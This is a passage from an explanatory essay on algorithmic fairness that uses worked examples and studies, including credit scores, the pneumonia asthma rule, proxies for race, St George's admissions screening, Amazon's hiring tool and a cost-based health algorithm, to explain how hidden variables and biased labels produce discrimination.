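A lower cut-off also reverses the effect in the rent example. At 79%, the income-only model approves everyone, including group A, whose true average is 78%. If the bank had known about rent, it would have refused 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Group A therefore gets more loans when rent is missing, but 30% of the additional borrowers will default, so the benefit to them is limited.

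American credit scores favor Black borrowers by one measure and white borrowers by another. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following four years, so the same score was too generous to Black borrowers relative to white ones. But among people who did not fall behind, Black people had scores 71 points lower on average than white people. This is another case of the conflict Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

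Blattner and Nelson offer a partial explanation for the first of these findings. In simulations, they reproduced this kind of repayment gap at equal scores even when the errors in the scores were random and favoured neither group, as long as the groups differed in their underlying risk. A high score is more often a lucky error in a group where few people have low risk. So a gap in repayment at the same score does not show that the scoring formula favours or penalises a group.

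### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of a hidden variable comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The data recorded which patients had asthma and which survived, but not the extra care.

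The slope formula shows how a harmful condition can appear protective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthma raises the risk of death by 5 percentage points when treatment is the same, that intensive care lowers it by 15 points, and that asthma patients are 60 percentage points more likely to get intensive care. The estimated effect of asthma is then 5 + (−15 × 0.60) = −4 points.

The rule accurately described past patients. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. The rule would have failed only when a hospital used it to send asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

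The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they scored 0.86 on a common measure of accuracy, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can read. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma rule too. They knew how to repair that rule, but not how to find others like it. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead, so no patient came to harm from the asthma rule.

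Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their new type of model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, so doctors can inspect every part. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared, but asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

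They suggest either deleting the asthma curve or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Redrawing is better for deciding whom to admit. Deleting the curve gives asthma patients roughly the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma, which is still too low for someone who might go home untreated. Adding a column for intensive care would not be enough, because the model has to predict the risk before anyone decides on treatment. The hospital would need to estimate what would happen to each patient without intensive care.

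### Thin credit records

In the pneumonia data, a single missing fact pushed the predictions for one group in one direction. The more common problem with credit records is that they contain little or no information about some people. Kambara and Luce (2025) report in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* that 2.7% of American adults had no credit record in December 2020, and another 9.8% had a record too sparse or too old for a common scoring model. Their agency, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had previously reported that 11.0% of adults had no record in 2010, but the correct figure was 5.8%. The original data had left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

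Blattner and Nelson studied how well credit scores work for people who do have records. They combined the credit reports of 50 million people with data on property and lenders, and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. Because nobody can see whether a refused applicant would have repaid a mortgage, they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another loan, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen one who defaults. It is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect scores. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes.

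They then tested whether the formula or the data was at fault. If the formula mainly fit the larger group, as in the example of the college with one test, then using separate models for each group or giving the smaller group more weight should have narrowed the gap. The researchers tried both, using 364,979 applicants and up to 219 features, and neither made a noticeable difference.

The contents of the records mattered much more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which made later behaviour harder to predict. Differences like these in the files accounted for about half of the gap in accuracy.

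The other half is harder to explain. It was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. The gap did not shrink when Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records, so it does not seem to arise because some groups borrow more from payday lenders, whose customers' defaults do not reach the main credit bureaus. They suggest that minority and low-income workers may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any past record.

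In a simulation of the mortgage market, giving everyone equally precise scores reduced the gaps in approval rates by up to half. This is an estimate from an economic model, not an experimental result. The simulation also doesn't show how to obtain the better information. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that banks could obtain it by approving some applicants with fairly low scores and seeing who pays, as some financial technology companies already do.

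### Adding rent and bank accounts

Another way is to use records that already exist elsewhere. Rent is the obvious candidate because it is among most tenants' largest monthly expenses. Toh (2026), in *Building Credit with Rent Data*, explains that American credit bureaus historically did not receive records of rent payments because rent is not a debt. But unpaid rent became a debt once a landlord passed it to a collection agency, which could report it. A tenant's credit record could therefore include missed payments but leave out years of on-time ones. The two main credit-scoring companies began to count reported rent in the mid-2010s, but in a 2025 survey only 13% of renters had their payments reported.

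The US Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, has tried something close to the third model in the rent example. Since October 2022, its automated scorecard has applied a lower threshold to first-time buyers who paid at least $300 a month in rent on time for a year. Lin and Perry, in *Updated Analysis on Positive Rental History*, count 6,060 loans that the scorecard accepted for this reason by August 2024. Black borrowers received 18.6% of them, compared with 12.4% of all the agency's home purchase loans in the period, though race is unknown for about 30% of borrowers. So far, the borrowers accepted for this reason have fallen behind slightly less often than those just above the normal threshold, as one would expect if paying rent on time reveals something that their scores did not reflect. The effect on access is small, because the additional approvals were about 0.6% of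 all the loans and the applicants could otherwise have gone through a manual review.

*Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters* (Harati, 2025) describes a small randomised trial by the Urban Institute, a research organisation. The institute randomly assigned 269 renters in subsidised housing either to have their rent reported or to wait. Reporting made them 12 percentage points more likely to have a credit score. The trial overlapped with pandemic aid for tenants, and a credit score does not guarantee a loan.

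Not every renter gains from the new column. Using a national survey in which people described their own credit scores, Toh estimates that 43% of renters could see relatively large improvements in their scores, while 17% could see small improvements or even declines because they had paid late. Among renters who cannot get as much credit as they want, 31% might gain little or lose. Some states and agencies therefore favour reporting only on-time payments, but lenders can still draw conclusions about renters with no reported payments. In the rent example, once the 500 punctual applicants can prove they paid on time, the bank knows that the other 500 have a 70% chance of repaying and lowers their score from 80% to 70%.

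Bank account records are more detailed than rent payments and cover income, savings and spending. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, added such data to ordinary credit records and compared models' predictions with how people repaid accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. At a cautious cut-off, a conventional model approved 65.2% of people. Bank data raised this by 0.5 percentage points, a machine learning method by 2.5 points, and the two together by 3.0 points. Predictions improved for every racial and income group they examined.

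Zhao and Cochran's finding that the better method helped far more than the additional data doesn't necessarily contradict Blattner and Nelson, because the two studies measured different things. A better method can improve predictions for everyone without narrowing the gap between groups. Zhao and Cochran's sample also included few people with little or no credit history and leaned towards higher incomes and good scores, so it largely left out the people whom bank data should help most. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, both large lenders, supported the publication.

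Better information may even widen some gaps. Bakker and colleagues conclude that scores would differ more by race if they predicted group differences in repayment more accurately. Income is not the main missing fact, since more than ten years of past and future income explained only 30% of the racial gap in repayment, and 20% of the gap among people with the same score. Parents' credit scores strongly predicted whether their children would fall behind on payments, even after the researchers accounted for the income and wealth of both generations.

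### Is the error discrimination or only inaccuracy?

People who call such errors mere inaccuracy can point out that the bank in the rent example treats everyone alike, since it looks only at income. It refuses punctual applicants from A and from B for the same reason, and the groups differ only in how many punctual members each has. The model makes the best use of the data it has, and no model contains every relevant fact. The error may also favour the group that people worry about, as it can in American credit scores. Blattner and Nelson note that the defects they call "bias" need not raise or lower a group's scores on average.

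On the other side, the legal idea of disparate impact exists for this situation. In the rent example, treating the groups equally means ignoring a fact that would have helped 80% of group B. Someone also decided what to record, since American lenders built a system that counts a homeowner's monthly payment as evidence of reliability but usually not a tenant's. History also explains some gaps in the records. In MIT Technology Review's *Bias isn’t the only problem with credit scores* (2021), Rashida Richardson, a lawyer who studies technology and race, notes that some communities may avoid traditional credit because they distrust banks. Past refusals also leave people with shorter records, which make their scores noisier and may lead to further refusals.

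The two positions are closer than they look, because both accept that what the bank could have done matters. A bank that doesn't know about the rent problem has made a mistake. If it knows that punctual tenants' scores are too low and that it could check their payments cheaply, but still ignores rent, it has made a choice, and the harm becomes "avoidable" in Barocas's sense. The case against the second model, which uses the group itself, is stronger still, because that model treats a punctual applicant from A unfairly by rejecting someone it would have approved as a member of B, even if its scores are correct on average.

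This test does not require a lender to record everything that predicts repayment. Recording parents' credit scores would make predictions more accurate, but it would also penalise people for the families they were born into. Some hidden variables can't be recorded at the time of application because they are future events, such as a job loss that causes a borrower to default.

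## Why does deleting race or sex from the data not prevent discrimination?

A model trained without race or sex can still discriminate because other columns may carry information about them. Computer scientists call deleting such protected attributes "fairness through unawareness". It guarantees that two applicants whose other features are identical get the same score, which rules out the crudest form of disparate treatment. But the deleted attribute becomes a hidden variable, and its effect moves to the columns that carry information about it, which are called proxies. Postcodes, first names and the dialect in which someone writes can all be proxies. An American health-care algorithm that excluded race still gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

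### Working out the group from other columns

Suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 loan applicants belong to group B, and the bank has deleted the column that records group membership. The data still includes three other features, each found in 80% of group B and 20% of everyone else. The features are independent within each group, so a member of B who has one of them is no more likely than other members to have another.

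| What the bank knows | Matching people from B | Matching people from outside B | Chance of belonging to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Has one of the features | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Has two | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Has all three | 102 | 6 | 94% |

Each feature multiplies the odds of belonging to B by four. The odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 1 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or 94%. An analyst who checked the columns one at a time would find that each gives only a 50% probability of belonging to B, and might keep all three.

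The 94% applies only to people who have all three features. If the features were rarer, at 40% in B and 10% elsewhere, the probability would still be 94%, but only about 13 of B's 200 members would have all three. Features can also overlap. If all three just reflect which neighbourhood someone lives in, knowing all of them reveals little more than knowing one. But a real table may have hundreds of columns, and a flexible model can combine them in ways no analyst would think to check.

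*Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the American bank Wells Fargo, cites credit-scoring research in which the borrower's type of device, whether they used a Mac or a PC, and whether their email address contained their name all helped to predict repayment. These facts correlate strongly with social and economic circumstances, which correlate with protected attributes. Modern software also generates hundreds of new features from the original ones in search of tiny gains in accuracy, and often nobody reviews them for proxies.

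### Why a proxy predicts the result

A proxy may predict the result because it indicates the group, for some other reason, or both. Suppose three employers each train a model to predict whether a new worker will stay for a year. None records group membership, and each model uses a single feature, whether the worker has a long commute. At all three, the share of workers from group B is 50 percentage points higher among long commuters than among other workers. The formula for omitted-variable bias gives the weight each model learns.

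| Employer | Effect of a long commute itself | Effect of belonging to B | Weight on a long commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free company bus, hostile supervisors | 0 | −20 points | 0 + (−20 × 0.50) = −10 |
| No bus, fair supervisors | −10 points | 0 | −10 + (0 × 0.50) = −10 |
| Slow bus, a few hostile supervisors | −5 points | −10 points | −5 + (−10 × 0.50) = −10 |

All three models subtract 10 points for a long commute because that weight is the most accurate in each case. The training data record who commutes far and who stays, but not why, so the algorithm cannot tell the three workplaces apart.

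The employer with fair supervisors has a real reason to consider the commute, although the rule still hurts group B more and a court might ask whether a bus would solve the problem. The employer with the free bus is penalising people for belonging to group B or for living near people who do. Group A workers with long commutes lose 10 points there because of supervisors' hostility towards group B.

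Deleting the commute column would remove a pure stand-in for the group at one employer and a valid predictor at another. An employer that deleted every feature correlated with a protected attribute might have few features left. Adding the group column would separate the effects, because the model would learn the values in the two middle columns of the table. In *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025) show how to divide the gap in a linear model's predictions into a direct part, from the weight on the protected attribute, and indirect parts, through correlated features. Deleting the attribute removes only the direct part. Even if the average prediction is the same in both groups, the predictions may be more spread out in one of them.

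### Amazon's delivery areas

In April 2016 Bloomberg reported that Amazon's free same-day delivery served white neighbourhoods better than Black ones in several American cities. According to Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016), reporters David Ingold and Spencer Soper copied the list of eligible postal codes from the source code of Amazon's website, combined it with census data on race, and calculated what share of each group lived inside the delivery area. In four cities, according to GeekWire, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to have access. In Boston the excluded area was Roxbury, which was surrounded by postal codes that had the service and whose population Fortune (2016) gives as about 59% Black and 15% white.

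Bloomberg had no evidence that Amazon considered race. Amazon said it had looked at the concentration of subscribers to Prime, its paid membership, the distance to its warehouses, and whether it could find delivery partners. Distance can hardly explain a gap in the middle of a served area. Amazon declined to share data on where its members lived, so the reporters could not test the other explanations.

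Membership is probably a proxy of the mixed kind. Amazon has a reason unrelated to race to use it, because delivery costs less per parcel when a van makes many stops on one street, but membership also depends on income, which differs by race. The criterion can also sustain itself, since people have less reason to subscribe where the best part of the service is unavailable. A person who drew the map by hand from the same criteria, without machine learning, would have produced the same gap. Within about two weeks of the report, Amazon promised to extend the service to Roxbury, the South Side of Chicago and the Bronx.

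A later dispute concerns a feature that a company has a more obvious reason to use. The District of Columbia sued Amazon in December 2024, alleging that the company had secretly stopped its fastest deliveries to two predominantly Black postal codes in 2022, as Hadero (2024) reported in *Lawsuit*. Amazon cited crime and the safety of customers and delivery partners in a reply printed in Insurance Journal (2024). The district accused the company of deceiving subscribers, so the case does not depend on whether safety justified the racial gap.

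### Race in medical images

Data can reveal race in ways that are harder to spot than a postcode in a table. Radiologists generally believed that X-rays do not reveal a patient's race, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict it in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They used patients' self-reported race and also tested the networks on images from other hospitals. On the AUC scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

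The researchers then looked for an explanation and did not find one. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density 0.54. Even a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. Networks could still predict race from X-rays even after the researchers had filtered them until no anatomy was recognisable. In most cases they did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with the whole, so a hospital could not remove the information by blacking out one part.

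Other medical data reveal race to varying degrees. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well but race poorly, apparently by relying on other differences between the patient groups. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted race using only the heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level of intensive-care patients. They compared 844 Black and 844 white patients matched for age, sex, diagnosis and severity, and reached an AUC of 0.74. The pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen by shining light through the skin, contributed most. Skin colour affects its readings, so the device itself put a proxy for race into the data. In models without blood pressure, replacing the clip's readings with oxygen levels measured through a line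 in an artery lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.60.

A network that can detect race when trained to do so may still not use race to diagnose pneumonia. To test this, researchers usually freeze a finished diagnostic model and train a small additional model to predict race from the first model's internal features. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* did this for models of chest, eye and skin disease, found substantial information about age, sex and race, and linked it to unequal performance. However, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in a network trained on ordinary photographs as in models trained to detect a single disease. This suggests that the disease models use race as a shortcut very little, if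 at all. Earlier findings that models miss more disease in Black patients also tended to disappear once Glocker's team accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

This may not hold for the newer, general-purpose models. Glocker's team found more pronounced racial differences in one of them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that another model missed disease more often in Black and female patients, and that these gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. A better test than looking for encoded race would be to vary how strongly a model encodes it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes training versions of a model that encode an attribute to different degrees, then checking whether the unfairness changes with the encoding.

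Attempts to remove demographic information from medical images have had modest success. *Drop the shortcuts* altered images to disguise demographic features and reported both less race detection and fairer diagnoses. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. On images from another hospital, cropping lowered the AUC for detecting race from 0.623 to 0.593 and the AUC for diagnosis only from 0.742 to 0.738. They call cropping an effective strategy, which seems too strong, because it did not reduce race detection on images from the original hospital. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups shrank from 0.078 to 0.068 on the outside images and grew slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035, on those from the original hospital.

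Removing race might also miss the problem. If a model gives all images from one group slightly higher scores, it can still rank sick patients above healthy ones equally well in every group, but more of that group's healthy patients cross a shared threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found this pattern. No model ranked patients significantly worse in one racial group than in another. But false positive rates differed significantly between groups in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 healthy X-rays, and in 54 models at the other, typically by 6. The pattern persisted when the researchers trained image encoders on racially balanced data, or on medical reports with demographic terms removed. They recommend examining the threshold for each group before retraining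 a model. A hospital can compare groups this way only if it knows each patient's group.

### How deletion can hurt the disadvantaged group

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, give an example in which a blind model does more harm than an informed one. A firm wants to predict which salespeople will sell most, and one feature is the manager's rating. Managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest rating. With invented numbers for 100 men and 100 women, the predictions look like this:

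| Salespeople | Share who will sell well | Prediction without sex | Prediction with sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men with a high rating | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50 men with a low rating | 40% | 53% | 40% |
| 100 women with a low rating | 60% | 53% | 60% |

The model without data on sex has to treat a low rating the same way for everyone. If the firm assigns its best clients to people with a prediction above 55%, no woman gets one. When the model is also given each person's sex, it learns that the ratings don't help predict anything for women, and all 100 women qualify.

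The same research group had tested the argument on college admissions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, contend that a concern for fairness should not change how a college predicts success, only how it uses the prediction, for instance by setting different cut-offs. Their data came from a national survey that followed American students from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000, and included 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. The models predicted who would have a college grade average below 2.75. The researchers then simulated a college that accepts such grades from 14% of its students, and compared how many Black students it could admit:

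| Prediction model | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|
| Ignores race | 7% |
| Ignores race, after averages of the features are equalised between groups | 11% |
| Uses race | 19% |

School records and test results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. Because the race-blind model applied one formula to everyone, it ranked some Black students among those most likely to get low grades, while the model that used race placed them, correctly, in the tenth least likely to. Admitting students by the race-blind model meant rejecting these students and accepting weaker Black students instead.

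The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The survey included only 469 Black students, all of whom had been admitted to some college, and the pattern might differ among students whom every college rejected. The simulated college could also choose how many students to admit from separate ranked lists of Black and white applicants, so its admission decisions took race into account even when the model's predictions ignored it.

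Deleting information other than race can also lead to racial discrimination if people make the final decision. Several American states and cities forbid employers to ask about criminal records early in the hiring process. The 2019 article cites field research suggesting that these bans made employers less willing to hire Black applicants, probably because some employers used race to guess who had a record.

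### The case for keeping race out

The legal objection is that scoring people by race or sex is disparate treatment, whatever the purpose. *Race-Aware Algorithms* asks whether builders who consider race to prevent bias against Black people have discriminated against white people. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, asks whether such a correction counts as an adverse action "because of" a protected characteristic. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged that courts would be uncomfortable with race-aware prediction, but thought the discomfort might be a mistake. At the time, US colleges could still consider race to promote diversity. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so an American college could hardly use the third model today.

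There is also a moral objection to using group membership in predictions. In the sales example, the model predicts 40% for a man and 60% for a woman with an identical file. The man may have had an unfair manager too, and it doesn't help him that ratings are accurate for men on average. The bank that used group membership in place of rent records likewise judged punctual applicants from group A by their group's average.

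The bank used the group to guess a missing fact about the applicant, whereas the sales firm used it to interpret a fact it had already recorded. The argument for using a protected attribute is stronger for the sales firm, because ignoring it means treating a worthless rating as information. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar example of two applicants who both scored 1,100 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. One comes from a suburb with excellent schools and a median family income of $145,000, and the other from a Chicago neighbourhood where the median is below $20,000. The second applicant almost certainly needed more effort and persistence to reach that score.

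But a college can take the neighbourhood into account without considering race, and the sales firm could discard the ratings. Recording the actual cause of a difference, where possible, satisfies both sides. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that race sometimes still helps to predict the result after a model has accounted for such facts, and in those cases the two sides still disagree about what a model may use to decide about a person. What a company may record is a separate question. Without data on race or sex, nobody can compare selection or error rates between groups, and *Race-Aware Algorithms* points out that discarding the data makes bias harder to detect.

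### Counterfactual fairness

A natural test for discrimination is to ask whether the prediction would have changed if the person had belonged to another group. The computer scientist Matt Kusner and three colleagues turned this into a formal definition in 2017, which they called counterfactual fairness. For a person from group *a* with features *x*, a prediction is fair if, for every other group *b* and every possible score:

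*P(score if the group were a | features x, group a) = P(score if the group were b | features x, group a)*

If the test changed only the entry in the group column, a blind model would pass automatically because it has no such column. The definition therefore requires a causal model, which specifies what influences what. An analyst first uses the person's recorded features to estimate the unmeasured causes behind them, such as talent. The analyst then changes the group, keeps those causes the same, and works out how every feature that depends on the group would have changed. Finally, the analyst runs the prediction model on the altered features and compares the new score with the original.

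Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 60 on a test, and group B scores 10 points lower than group A on average. An applicant from B scores 55 and is refused. If the test is in a second language for members of B, and this lowers each of their scores by 10 points, the applicant would have scored 65 as a member of A. By this definition the refusal is unfair, even though the college never looked at the applicant's group. Suppose instead that members of B score lower because they happen to have less educated parents, and belonging to B is not the reason for that. The applicant would then have scored 55 as a member of A too and still been refused, so by the same definition the decision is fair.

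The college's table of groups and scores may be identical in both situations. Even an accurate estimate of the average effect would not show the effect on one applicant. The language might lower the scores of half the members of B by 20 points and not affect the other half. The average loss is still 10 points, but this applicant would have scored either 75 or 55. Nobody can observe the same applicant in both groups, so the answer depends on what the analyst assumes about unmeasured causes.

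Critics also doubt that "the same person with a different race" is a clear idea. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) repeats an objection by the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann that tests based on this idea treat race as skin colour alone, when it is a social category that affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them. If all of that changes along with race, it is hard to say whether the applicant is still the same person.

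Some researchers count only certain causal routes from the group to the prediction as unfair. This helps with mixed proxies, because an employer predicting whether workers will stay could accept the effect of a long commute but reject the effect of hostile supervisors. But the analyst must know the full causal diagram, and someone still has to decide which routes are fair. A long commute may seem a less fair reason for a lower score if members of group B live far away because landlords near the office refuse to rent to them.

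## How does past unequal treatment get into the data?

Inherited social bias often enters data as the recorded result of something people did earlier and elsewhere. For example, the employer's table includes the long commutes that landlords cause by turning away members of group B, but it doesn't include the landlords. This bias can enter by three routes, shown here with invented examples from hiring.

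| Route | What the model predicts | Earlier unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The label is itself a human decision | Whether staff invited the applicant to an interview | Staff marked women down |
| The label is a real quantity that unequal treatment has shaped | How much the person sold in the first year | Managers gave men the richest clients |
| A feature reflects unequal opportunity, although it and the label are accurate | Whether the person passes a fair programming test, judging by years of practice | Schools offered computing mainly to boys |

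An employer can look for a better label than interview decisions or raw sales. Every entry in the last example is correct, so people disagree about whether anything needs fixing. Prejudice can also determine who gets a label at all, and text can contain stereotypes.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of a London medical school and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the initial screening of applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he found reading applications slow and hoped a program would treat applicants more consistently. He studied how he and his colleagues chose, wrote rules that imitated them, and adjusted the rules until the program's results matched theirs. In 1979 the school had both the program and the assessors grade the applicants, and they agreed 90–95% of the time. By 1982 the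 program did all the initial screening.

Franglen did by hand what a learning algorithm does automatically, with the panel's grades as the label. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how he copied the panel's bias along with its academic judgement. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. IEEE Spectrum reports that an applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name and that women lost three points on average.

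The program may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or origin. The school made offers to about 70% of the people it interviewed, so if those 60 were typical of interviewees, around 40 of them missed out on a place each year.

The high agreement with the panel had reassured the school's administrators, but it only measured how well the program copied the panel. Suppose a panel unfairly rejects 60 of 2,000 applicants, and a program makes the same decisions except that it interviews those 60 in place of 60 others. This fairer program disagrees with the panel about 120 people, so it scores 94% on the school's test, while a program that also copies the unfair rejections scores 100%.

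Some staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces in an internal review. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and had only a marginal effect. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, went to the Commission for Racial Equality, a British public body, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school accepted the finding and revised its procedures, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1988). It also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

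St George's was probably not the worst offender. *A Blot on the Profession* notes that 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. But St George's had written down its assessors' habits as scoring rules, which gave the commission evidence it could hardly have got from a panel's private deliberations.

Lowry and Macpherson also considered why the assessors might have marked down applicants with foreign names. One possible reason was that some overseas doctors did not speak English well enough to practise. But everyone who applied on the standard form would have had good English, and a school that is worried about language can test it. Marking down foreign names for this reason is statistical discrimination, and it is inefficient because an applicant's English is easy to check.

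### Amazon's résumé tool

In 2014 Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to automate the search for new staff. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project, based on interviews with five people familiar with it. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, and had them rate applicants from one to five stars. It trained the models on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

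By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings for technical jobs were biased by sex. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but could not rule out that they would pick up other proxies. It disbanded the team by early 2017. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

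Writers disagree about what kind of bias Amazon's hiring tool had. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* treats the tool as encoding existing human bias. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* emphasises who was in the data, arguing that a tool that looks for résumés like those it was trained on is almost bound to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) classifies society's prejudices and imbalanced data sets as separate causes of bias.

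To compare the two readings, suppose that 900 men and 100 women applied in the past, and that the word "women's" appears on every woman's résumé and on no man's.

| Past recruiters | Men hired | Women hired | Model that predicts who gets hired | Model that looks for résumés like past hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated everyone alike | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 | No penalty for "women's" | Penalty, since 90% of past hires lack the word |
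| Marked women down | 90 of 900 | 5 of 100 | Penalty of 5 percentage points | Larger penalty, since 95% lack it |

If a model learns from both successful and unsuccessful applicants, a shortage of women doesn't by itself produce a penalty, because the model compares hiring rates. Prejudiced recruiters would explain a penalty, and so would an unrecorded difference between male and female applicants, through omitted-variable bias. If the tool instead scored résumés by their similarity to earlier ones, the shortage of women would be enough to produce the penalty, even if the recruiters were fair. Rare words also get unreliable weights by chance, but chance alone should have raised the score for "women's" in some of the 500 models and lowered it in others.

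Dastin's sources described the résumés but not the label the tool was trained to predict, so the case fits either reading. Each reading calls for a different repair. If the tool scored applicants by their likeness to those résumés, Amazon could have fixed it by training it to tell good hires from bad ones. If the tool learned from recruiters who had marked women down, their decisions were the wrong thing to predict, and more résumés from women would not have helped.

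### Predicting cost instead of illness

A label can also mislead when it isn't based on anyone's judgement. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. Researchers usually have to test commercial systems from the outside, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and data on the patients' later health.

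The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm did not use race. Its features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it was well calibrated for that label. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and white patients had costs of $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

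When the researchers compared patients' health, however, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The gap in the blood marker for diabetes was large enough to imply a 30% difference in the risk of death.

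Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. For the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost $1,801 less a year, or $1,144 less when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of treatment a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means four conditions for the white patient and five for the Black patient. An algorithm that predicts cost more accurately will rank these two patients as equals more reliably.

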